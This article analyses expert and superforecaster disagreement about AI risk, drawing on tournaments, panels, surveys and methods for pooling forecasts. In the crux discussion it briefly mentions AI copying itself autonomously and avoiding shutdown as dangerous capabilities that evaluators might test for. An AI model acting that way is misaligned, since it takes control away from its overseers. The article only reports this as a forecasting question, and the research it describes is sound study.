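Private knowledge about AI could explain why forecasters still disagree after sharing their arguments, but several results count against it. Someone with special insight into AI should also differ from others about the near future, yet the tournament's organizers found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least concerned about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions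 that had resolved by mid-2025. People who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Knowing more about AI would hardly raise someone's estimate of nuclear war, whereas a general belief that civilization is fragile, or a habit of writing larger numbers, would raise their estimates for both.

Different timelines explain only a small part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. In a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Follow-up participants' unconditional medians in the tournament had been 0.225% and 2%. Assuming AGI by 2070 therefore narrows the gap by about a sixth in log odds.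 The comparison is rough because the follow-up question defined extinction less precisely and two more experts answered it.

It is uncertain, however, how much the participants exchanged. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was among the more concerned about AI. He reports being aware of only a small fraction of the 169 participants and noticing nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. In the discussion below the institute's announcement, one reader gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Another participant recalls that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their teammates were about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

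Reciprocal scoring encouraged people to learn what others thought, but they could do this without reconsidering their own views. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk still overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The probabilities were therefore not common knowledge, so Aumann's theorem does not strictly apply.

### A smaller and closer debate

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a second project that addressed some of these weaknesses. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 concerned participants, all domain experts. The concerned group came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy,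 which funded the project. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls.

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
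| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover) were about 25 percentage points apart at the start and about 20 at the end. This narrowing exaggerates the effect of the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. In odds, the groups differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and 210 at the end.

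Low effort does not explain this result well. Participants worked for 25 to 100 hours, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that the disagreement does not come from misunderstanding or a lack of engagement. The concerned participants put in less than half as many hours as the skeptics, but even the skeptics barely changed their forecasts.

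The main task was to find cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics said such a demonstration would worry them more than theoretical arguments had. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

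An invented example helps explain why even a good crux closes so little of the gap between groups. Suppose the concerned are at 25% and the skeptics at 1%, and the crux is whether evaluators will find dangerous capabilities. The concerned see a 60% chance of such a finding, and would move to 30% if it happens and 17.5% if it doesn't. The skeptics put the chance at 20%, and would move to 3% or 0.5%. Each group's current forecast is the average of its two possible later forecasts, weighted by the probabilities it gives them, as consistency requires. An observer who gives the crux a 40% chance, halfway between the groups, expects the gap to shrink from 24 points to 21. If both groups and the observer gave the crux the same probability, the expected gap would stay at 24 points however strongly each side reacted, unless the skeptics' forecast rose above that of the concerned. A crux can therefore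 be expected to narrow the gap only if the groups already disagree about the crux itself, and these groups' main disagreements concern what happens after 2030.

The concerned group's strongest cruxes were also different from the skeptics'. They were about efforts to make AI pursue its developers' intended goals, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Much of the evidence that would change one group's forecasts would not change the other's.

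The thousand-year estimates are much closer, with group medians of 30% and 40%, a factor of only 1.6 in odds. They cover a wider set of harms, including AI halving the human population or reducing average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. Because the question both extended the time limit and added milder outcomes, it is unclear how much each change narrowed the gap. The XPT follow-up survey suggests that a longer time limit narrows it even without milder outcomes. When the survey moved the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, one group's median rose from 1% to 3% and the other's from 6% to 7%.

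Much of the disagreement thus seems to be about speed. Both groups think very capable AI will probably exist by 2100, but the skeptics expect it to take centuries longer to displace humans as the main force in the world. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a summary of an interview with Karger, lists a similar disagreement over whether change will be gradual or abrupt, along with different views of how well societies coordinate and how resilient they are. Some of the long-run agreement may be shared ignorance, though. Many participants in both groups said they had no confident predictions about distant events, and people who are unsure may well give a probability of about a third.

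### Disagreement about what AI will do to the economy

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues looked for the source of disagreement without holding a debate. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Everyone saw the same historical data and descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast economic outcomes both overall and assuming a given scenario occurs.

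As in LEAP, the analysis separates forecasters' own uncertainty from the disagreement between them. Karger and colleagues then divide each part again, according to whether it concerns which scenario will occur or what happens within a scenario. For the share of American adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, the four parts are as follows:

| Group | Uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Uncertainty over which scenario | Disagreement over which scenario |
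|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Economists | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters | 71.8% | 25.4% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Public | 57.8% | 40.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

AI experts forecast five outcomes for both 2030 and 2050, giving ten results. In all ten, disagreement about which scenario will occur makes up less than 1% of the total variance. Disagreement about what a given scenario would do to the outcome makes up between 12%, for median household income in 2030, and 62%, for participation.

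The AI experts disagree about how fast AI will progress, with a quarter of them putting the rapid scenario at 5% or less and a quarter at 20% or more. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 is 60% overall and 54% if progress is rapid. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 5% to 20% therefore lowers expected participation by only about one percentage point, while the standard deviation of the experts' combined distribution is nearly seven points.

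This result conflicts with Cunningham's (2025) argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about AI. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030. Two experts can choose the same scenario and still expect very different AI in 2050, and that difference counts as disagreement within the scenario. Among AI experts, disagreement within scenarios rises from 16% of the variance for participation in 2030 to 62% for 2050, as one would expect if their views of AI diverge after 2030. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different mixtures of abilities under one label, but think the effect was small because the respondents' written explanations were broadly consistent.

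Those explanations give some support to the idea of differing priors. Economists mostly cited historical growth rates, delays in adopting technology, demographics and how institutions respond to change. Karger and colleagues conclude that priors about economics and institutions shaped these considerations more than the assumed AI scenario did. The AI experts' forecasts for 2050 also support the idea, since disagreement makes up over 60% of their variance, more than differences in evidence alone should produce in the long run. But a single question is weak evidence, and overconfidence would have the same effect.

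### Different priors, or different parts of the same evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration as starting from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrives, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans spread. Both patterns are public knowledge, but the groups disagreed about which is the better guide to AI and about how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

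People who start from different priors usually end up close together when they have enough data. This fits the pattern that *The Extinction Tournament* describes in the XPT, where experts and superforecasters gave similar answers on questions with a usable historical record but disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a catastrophe caused by AI.

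A defender of the information-diversity model can reply that having access to evidence is different from using it. Lu Hong and Scott Page developed this idea in *Interpreted and Generated Signals* (2009). A generated signal is a separate noisy reading of the world, like a measurement. An interpreted signal is a prediction someone makes by sorting the facts into their own categories, so two people can get different signals from the same evidence.

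Suppose a plan will work if and only if two independent conditions hold, and each has a 50% chance of holding. Two people read the same file on the plan. One checks only the first condition, finds that it holds and gives the plan a 50% chance. The other does the same with the second condition. If they combined their findings, they would know that the plan will work. Forecasters of AI risk could likewise be using different parts of a common literature. Among the arguments that Hadshar lists from XPT teams, some concern the difficulty of killing people in remote places, and others concern AI systems that improve themselves.

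This reply is persuasive for an ordinary survey, whose respondents never hear each other's reasons, but it is harder to defend after a debate. The second reader in the example would change their answer as soon as someone pointed out the first condition. But the skeptics heard the concerned group's arguments, could summarize them accurately, and moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%. They had evidently considered those arguments and given them little weight.

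One could still say that the skeptics were not using the evidence, but that would make the model very hard to refute. If the evidence people use is defined as whatever would justify their answers, any disagreement between calibrated forecasters counts as a difference in information, and no debate could show otherwise. The model can be tested in two ways. Outcomes can show whether individuals are calibrated and whether extremizing helps, or an analyst can specify in advance what each person is missing, supply it and predict how their forecasts will change. The first test is unavailable for human extinction, and the adversarial collaboration, which came fairly close to the second, gave the model little support.

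Stubbornness remains a serious alternative to differing priors as an explanation for persistent disagreement. Karger and colleagues (2025) argue that the XPT result would be puzzling if participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they ran little risk of an embarrassing error. They note that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. Differing priors would produce the same pattern, because short-range questions come with more data. The proponents' overestimates of other people's forecasts are better evidence of biased reasoning, but they concern only one side, and neither side changed its mind.

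Social ties may also matter. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of surprising news, though they may also defer to friends and colleagues. In either case, participants seem to have treated opinions as evidence, as Aumann's argument requires, but given much less weight to opinions from the other side.

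### What a pooled number means if priors differ

An average of log odds is the average of people's priors plus the average of the evidence they have added. If their priors differ, the pooled forecast includes a prior that nobody chose and that depends on who took part. Suppose every XPT participant had given their group's median for extinction by 2100. The geometric mean of odds for 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts would be 0.64%. If the group sizes were swapped, it would be 1.8%, even though neither group had learned anything new.

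The choice of rule matters even more when the groups are as far apart as they were in the adversarial collaboration. If the final medians of 0.12% and 20% are weighted equally, their arithmetic mean is 10% and their geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. Extremizing the 1.7% from a baseline of 50%, by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor of 1.73, gives 0.09%. This is lower than the skeptics' forecast, even though the concerned group would say its evidence points towards a catastrophe.

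The participants came close to being well-informed people who had heard both sides, and they still disagreed. None of these figures is therefore an estimate of what such a person would believe. A pooled number can serve as a compromise, but a reader who finds one group's starting point more reasonable has no reason to adopt it.

Reporting the groups separately lets readers see whether the disagreement affects their decision. Both groups' final medians justify a precaution worth taking at any risk above 0.1%. Only the concerned group's median justifies one worth taking only above 5%, and a pooled figure of 10% would hide that difference. The disagreement sometimes matters less than its size suggests. When the XPT's organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. One skeptic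 in the adversarial collaboration thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

A spread also has drawbacks, because it mixes noise and wording effects with considered disagreement and lets readers pick whichever end they like. Some decisions, such as setting an insurance premium, need a single probability, so publishing both a spread and a single figure can help. In their economic survey, Karger and colleagues use medians for the main results and a separate combined distribution to show disagreement. They warn that this distribution may not be the most accurate forecast, but keep it because methods that aim for calibration would remove the disagreement they want to study.

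## What happens when respondents draw on the same information

Shared evidence can bias a whole survey, just as the wording of a question can. If 2,000 researchers have seen the same overstated benchmark result, their HLMI forecasts will tend to be too early, and surveying another 2,000 people who saw it won't correct the bias.

### How many independent experts a survey is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with correlated errors are together worth a smaller number of independent ones. The simplest case is one in which everyone's error has the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ (rho). The average of N answers then has an error variance of

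σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

With independent errors, it would be σ²/N. So N experts are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 2,000 respondents and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 400.8, and the whole survey is worth about five independent experts.

| Correlation ρ | 10 respondents | 100 respondents | 2,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
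| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a ρ of 0.2, the first ten respondents are equivalent to 3.6 independent experts, and the other 1,990 add only 1.4. The formula has the same form as γ in the information-diversity model, with the correlation between errors in place of the overlap in evidence. A low effective number means that the average is much less reliable than the sample size suggests, whereas a low γ means that the pooler should extremize little.

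We can't estimate ρ from the spread of answers, because a shared error shifts all the answers together. A margin of error based on the spread therefore includes only people's separate errors. If ρ is 0.2, a fifth of each person's error variance is shared and four-fifths is separate, so the shared error is typically about half the standard deviation of the answers. For the 17-year HLMI forecast from ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format, a shared error of that size gives a range of roughly 11 to 27 years. If all the errors were independent, the forecast would be uncertain by about half a year.

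Nobody has measured ρ for AI timelines, but ESPAI's wording experiment suggests that 0.2 is plausible. The two HLMI formats gave forecasts that differed by a factor of two. If we treat these formats as a random sample of all possible formats, the answers of people who read the same format correlate at about 0.2. This is higher than the 12% of variance that the format explains within the survey, because two sampled formats usually lie closer to their own midpoint than to the average of all possible formats. Two formats are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the 0.2 figure leaves out any errors from shared evidence.

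Adding people who make different errors improves a survey more than adding people who make the same ones. Suppose the correlation between respondents' errors, ρ, is 0.2 within each of two professions and zero between them. Twenty people from each profession then provide as much information as 8.3 independent experts, which is more than 2,000 people from either profession alone would provide.

Keeping forecasters apart can also lower the correlation between their errors. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports experiments that restricted what randomly selected users could see on Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of company earnings. Their forecasts became more independent, and the consensus became more accurate. This is compatible with the finding from the IARPA tournament that working in teams made people more accurate, because discussion can reduce each person's error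 while making errors more correlated. Suppose it halves the variance of each person's error but raises ρ from 0.05 to 0.2. The error variance of the average then falls by a quarter for a five-person team but doubles for a group of 2,000.

### Signs of shared information in LEAP

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports few significant differences between professions' forecasts. Its first three surveys covered 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. The analysts compared each pair of professions on every forecast for which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

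Shared evidence could explain why the professions' forecasts are so similar, and the panelists' written reasons show some of it. Experts who thought AI would probably help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 most often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind, who said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. If 50 people raise their forecasts because of that remark, those 50 changes add only one piece of evidence to the pool.

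The groups were also small, and the LEAP team warns that the comparisons had limited statistical power. With about 70 people in each group, a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation would be significant only about 22% of the time. But if every pair of professions differed by that much, about 90 of the 408 comparisons would have been significant. The same people answered many related questions, so the count of significant results is less reliable than it would be with 408 independent tests. Even so, the gaps between professions are probably small. The tests could detect differences between groups, since superforecasters and experts differed significantly on about 30% of forecasts even though only 60 superforecasters took part.

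Recruitment is another possible cause. LEAP chose people from all four professions for their work on AI, and an economist who studies AI may follow much the same news as a computer scientist. The expert respondents were also more likely to have ties to effective altruism than those invited (28% compared with 14%), though reweighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results.

Close agreement between the four professions' medians does not establish that individual panelists have the same evidence. If every profession includes some people who have used unreleased models and others who have watched companies struggle to adopt AI, the four medians will be close even though individuals know different things. Agreement also does not show that the professions' forecasts share an error. The medians would be close together if independent errors largely canceled within each profession,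 leaving all four near the truth, or if a large error common to all four left them far from it.

LEAP's respondents shared one input that later changed. When they forecast the percentage of US work hours assisted by generative AI, the survey showed them a figure of 2% for November 2024, from an early version of a working paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the LEAP team now uses its midpoint, 4.1%.

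The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the 2% baseline that respondents saw but just over four times the revised baseline of 4.1%. If the survey had shown 4.1%, an expert who expected a ninefold increase would have answered 37%, one who expected a rise of 16 percentage points would have answered 20%, and one who ignored the baseline would still have answered 18%. The published forecasts do not show how many people reasoned in each way. The 2% figure may still be right, since it lies within the revised range. If it was too low, it could have lowered the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public together, and a larger panel would have had the same problem. Researchers could measure how much the baseline matters by showing different plausible baselines to random halves of the panel.

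### A question about colleagues

LEAP asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030, so each forecast depended partly on the panelist's view of the other panelists. The institute first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election. The relationship between the two numbers here is

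expected share choosing "rapid" = p × (share if progress is rapid) + (1 − p) × (share if it is not),

where p is the panelist's own probability of rapid progress. Suppose p is 23%. The panelist thinks 90% of colleagues would recognize rapid progress if it happened, and 20% would choose "rapid" even if it hadn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. This is the right answer if LEAP scores the question by squared error. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

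The published average of 23% is compatible with different beliefs about the chance of rapid progress. By the same calculation, respondents with those opinions of their colleagues would see only about a 4% chance. If they instead expected 90% of their colleagues to choose "rapid" when it was true and nobody to choose it otherwise, they would see about a 26% chance.

The institute accepted this criticism and, by 2 December 2025, had reworded the finding to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's coauthors defended the format in a reply to Bouchard because it makes the question possible to score. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but LEAP can count how many panelists chose each one and reward accurate forecasts. Asking panelists for their own probabilities as well would have separated their beliefs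 about AI from their beliefs about colleagues.

Bouchard also worried that the scenarios could push answers upwards. Even the slow scenario includes AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that took an experienced person eight hours in 2025, and robots that can make coffee in some homes. There is no option for less progress. The coauthor replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. No one has tested a version with a lower starting point. If the scenarios did influence people, they probably moved many answers in the same direction, which would be another source of shared error.

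### Why one set of forecasts cannot reveal the overlap

The single-question method from Satopää and colleagues infers shared evidence from similar forecasts. It has no term for random error, so when people share all their evidence but answer carelessly, it attributes the differences in their forecasts to different evidence.

Suppose five people have seen the same evidence, which supports a probability of 70%. They make random errors that happen to cancel on the probit scale, and answer 47%, 59%, 70%, 80% and 87%. Averaging the probits gives 70%, the right answer. The information-diversity model, fitted to the same answers by maximum likelihood, gives a pooled probability of 85%. It estimates that each person uses 31% of the available evidence and that any two share about half of what they use, although they share all of it.

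| Random error | Answers | Estimated overlap | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% from everyone | 1 | 70% |
| Moderate | 59%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 80% | 0.82 | 73% |
| Large | 47%, 59%, 70%, 80%, 87% | 0.51 | 85% |

The pooled forecast becomes more confident as these five people answer more carelessly. Satopää and colleagues prove that their method extremizes whenever at least two forecasts differ, so even a little noise makes the pooled forecast more extreme.

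Yet 85% would be correct if the five respondents had different evidence with that overlap. The same five numbers can arise either way. Surveying more respondents would give a more precise estimate of the spread but wouldn't reveal its cause. The BIN model can separate noise from information, but only with many resolved questions.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, show that the ambiguity can be much worse. They model two yes-or-no questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In both models, two-thirds of respondents vote yes with 67% confidence and one-third vote no with 83% confidence, so the average probability of yes is 50%. The correct answer is no for Philadelphia, since the capital is Harrisburg, and yes for Columbia. No rule that uses only votes and confidence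 can get both right, even though every respondent reasons perfectly.

### Picking the answer that is more popular than expected

The remedy that Prelec and colleagues propose is to ask respondents one more question, namely what percentage of people will vote yes. The pooler then chooses whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted, the "surprisingly popular" answer. Their model of the two questions works as follows:

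| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Shared baseline probability of yes | 58% | 33% |
| Yes votes if yes is correct | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if no is correct | 67% | 17% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Respondents know how people would vote if the answer were yes and how they would vote if it were no, but they don't know which answer is correct. Their predictions therefore fall between the two percentages. For Philadelphia, the predictions fall between 67% and 95% yes votes and average 81%. The actual share is only 67%, which suggests that the answer is no.

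Nearly everyone knows that Philadelphia is a large and famous city in Pennsylvania, which is the reason to say yes when asked whether it is the state capital. Fewer people know that the capital is Harrisburg. Those who do tend to expect others to get the question wrong, while those who don't expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People's predictions of how others will vote therefore help show which votes rest on common knowledge.

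Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which respondents also reported their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence. The reduction in errors was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that others' answers would split almost evenly, so their predictions added little information.

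The art prices show how a group can count a shared baseline many times. Professionals know that most artworks sell for less than $30,000, so each sensibly leans towards a low price when unsure. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. In effect, the surprisingly popular method lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

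For AI timelines, the method could choose between yes and no on whether HLMI will probably arrive by 2047, but it would not yield a probability. The tests used questions that already had answers. Prelec and colleagues note that if the available evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. They suggest asking explicitly which answer is more likely given current evidence.

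### Moving the average away from what everyone knows

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, developed a method called pivoting that produces a pooled numerical estimate. Each respondent gives an estimate and guesses the average of everyone else's estimates. The pooler then moves the average estimate away from the average guess.

A hypothetical example shows why this can work. Suppose published evidence supports a 20% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030. Many respondents also have private evidence, and someone who could see all of it would forecast 45%. Each respondent weights the published evidence at 60% and their private evidence at 40%, so the average forecast is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 45%, or 30%.

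When respondents guess what others will forecast, they know that the others have seen the published evidence, but they don't know the others' private evidence. Their best guess is that it will, on average, support their own forecast. The average guess is therefore 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30%, or 24%, which is 6 points below the average forecast of 30%. Because the guesses are closer than the forecasts to the published evidence, this gap indicates whether the private evidence raises or lowers the forecasts.

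Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, compares several sizes of correction:

| Rule | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | average forecast | 30% |
| Minimal pivot | 2 × average forecast − average guess | 36% |
| Neutral pivot | 3 × average forecast − 2 × average guess | 42% |
| Full pivot | average forecast + gap / weight on private evidence | 45% |

The full pivot recovers the right answer, but the pooler needs to know the 40% weight. If only some respondents have private evidence, the pooler also needs to know how many do. The minimal pivot requires neither number because it makes the smallest correction the model allows. Rilling proposes the neutral pivot, which makes the largest correction that never does worse on average than leaving the forecasts alone, provided the group is large and fits the model.

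Pivoting also addresses the baseline problem. Extremizing from 50% by squaring the odds would lower the 30% in the example to about 16%, further from the right answer. Pivoting raises it because it moves the forecast away from the respondents' guesses instead of away from 50%.

Asking each person to guess the others' average forecast also helps with the five people who answered 47%, 59%, 70%, 80% and 87%, whose mean is about 69%. If they know they have the same evidence and are unaware of their own errors, each expects the others to answer as they did. The average guess is then also 69%, and pivoting changes nothing. If they have different evidence, with the overlap the model estimated, they should expect the others to be nearer 50%, with an average guess of about 59%. The minimal pivot then gives 78%, which is closer than the mean to the correct 85%. The guesses can therefore distinguish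 two cases in which the forecasts are identical, although with only five people, random errors in the guesses could hide the difference.

Rilling compared pivoting with other methods on twelve datasets. The error in this selection is the root mean squared error, in different units for different tasks:

| Task | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of a coin, with private flips for everyone | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
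| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| General knowledge, fifth of five difficulty levels | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.422 |
| College basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

Both pivots beat the plain average on all twelve datasets. The gain was about 29% for the coins, where the experimenters had given participants private and shared flips that matched the model, but less than 1% for the basketball games, the task closest to forecasting world events. Those games may have offered little private information to recover.

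In their coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that both forecasts and guesses drifted towards 50%, perhaps because participants already believed that coins are fair. As a result, the minimal pivot helped most when a coin's true chance of heads was near 50% and less when it was near 0 or 100%. Extremizing from 50% should show the opposite pattern. For rare events such as an AI catastrophe, pivoting may therefore help little even if people have private evidence.

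The model also treats private evidence as an unbiased sample, like extra flips of the same coin. That is reasonable for evidence such as having seen how often a few companies use AI, but it is a poor description of a theoretical argument about extinction. Pivoting also cannot correct a shared mistake that nobody has private evidence against. If LEAP's 2% baseline was too low and no panelist knew better, forecasts and guesses would both be too low, with no gap between them for pivoting to use.

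### What LEAP and the XPT would have to supply

LEAP could collect the necessary data by adding one item to its existing questions, asking panelists to guess the average of other panelists' current forecasts. Its scenario question doesn't provide this data because panelists predicted what others would say in 2030, once those people had seen what happened, and did not state their own probabilities.

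The XPT came closer because its reciprocal scoring required participants to predict other people's forecasts. To use the XPT's data for pivoting, an analyst would need two separate numbers from each participant, their own forecast and their prediction of the rest of the group's, on the same question and from the same stage of the tournament. In the milestone example, a respondent whose evidence supports 40% should expect others to average 28%. If the organizers rewarded people only for matching the group, that respondent would report 28%, and the data would lose most of their private evidence.

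Forecasts made before the debates would be more useful than later ones, because the gap between forecasts and guesses should shrink once people have shared their private evidence.

Pivoting also requires respondents to guess reasonably well what others think, and the evidence on this is not encouraging. Few ESPAI respondents thought they disagreed a lot with the typical AI researcher, despite the huge spread of answers. If respondents assume that others share their view, their average guess of others' forecasts will stay close to their own average forecast, and pivoting will change little even when their evidence differs.

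Differing priors cause a more serious problem, because pivoting assumes everyone starts from the same beliefs. Suppose a group has equal numbers of skeptics who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and concerned experts who put it at 20%, as in the adversarial collaboration's final medians. Their mean is about 10%. If the skeptics guess that the group's average is 10% and the concerned experts guess 15%, overestimating other people's concern as the XPT's strong proponents of AI risk did, the average guess is 12.5%. The minimal pivot then lowers the pooled risk from 10% to 7.6% because of the concerned experts' overestimate, even though nobody has supplied evidence that the risk is lower.

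It would be safest to try pivoting first on LEAP's short-range questions. These resolve within a few years, and many concern quantities such as work hours or investment, which suit the model better than one-time events. If panelists guessed each other's answers to these questions, analysts could compare pivoting with the plain average before applying it to forecasts for 2100.

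## How pooled AI forecasts have scored against outcomes

Forecasts of HLMI or human extinction may not resolve for decades, but many forecasts of smaller steps in AI have already resolved. Analysts can use these to check how accurate the pooled forecasts were and whether extremizing would have helped.

### Short-term milestones from the 2016 survey

Respondents to the 2016 ESPAI estimated when 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or folding laundry, would become feasible, meaning that a leading lab could get AI to do them within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) compared their median dates with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023. The forecasts implied that about 9 of the tasks would be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that 10 were. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which would have worsened to about 0.27 if all the dates had been 1.5 times more distant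 and to 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times closer.

The experts were thus about right on the overall pace but worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Levermore rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%, but drawing straight lines between the survey's dates gives finer probabilities. For example, a task with a 10% chance after 5 years and a 50% chance after 10 has a 14% chance after 5.5 years, the horizon Levermore used. These probabilities average 29% and score 0.216, the same as giving every task a 29% chance.

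Because some of these tasks became feasible and others did not, they allow a small test of extremizing. The table shows the effect of multiplying each forecast's distance from a baseline, in log odds, by a factor a:

| Adjustment | Baseline | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.216 |
| a = 2 | 50% | 0.249 |
| a = 2 | 29% | 0.267 |
| a = 2 | 10% | 0.294 |
| a = 0.5 | 29% | 0.201 |

Extremizing the forecasts away from any of the three baselines made them worse, while moving them halfway back to their own average made them slightly better. The experts apparently had some idea of which tasks would come first, but their forecasts differed too much from task to task. This evidence is weak because the improvement from 0.216 to 0.201 is only about half a point of squared error in total over 32 tasks, and Levermore's judgments were partly subjective, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15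 for the number of tasks achieved.

The mistakes also clustered by field. AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Labs had achieved some tasks with forecast probabilities of 14% to 24%, including transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. Winning at *StarCraft* and *Angry Birds* had probabilities of 54% and 80%, but Levermore found no public evidence that AI could do either to the survey's standard. Independent errors would not cluster by field like this, especially in the median of many answers.

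### Metaculus questions about AI

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall tendency for the pooled forecasts on those 69 questions to be too high or too low. The forecasts had underestimated scores on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors canceled out.

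Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and the pooled forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters. This would happen if pooling 25 forecasts is enough to cancel most of the individual noise and the forecasters share the remaining error.

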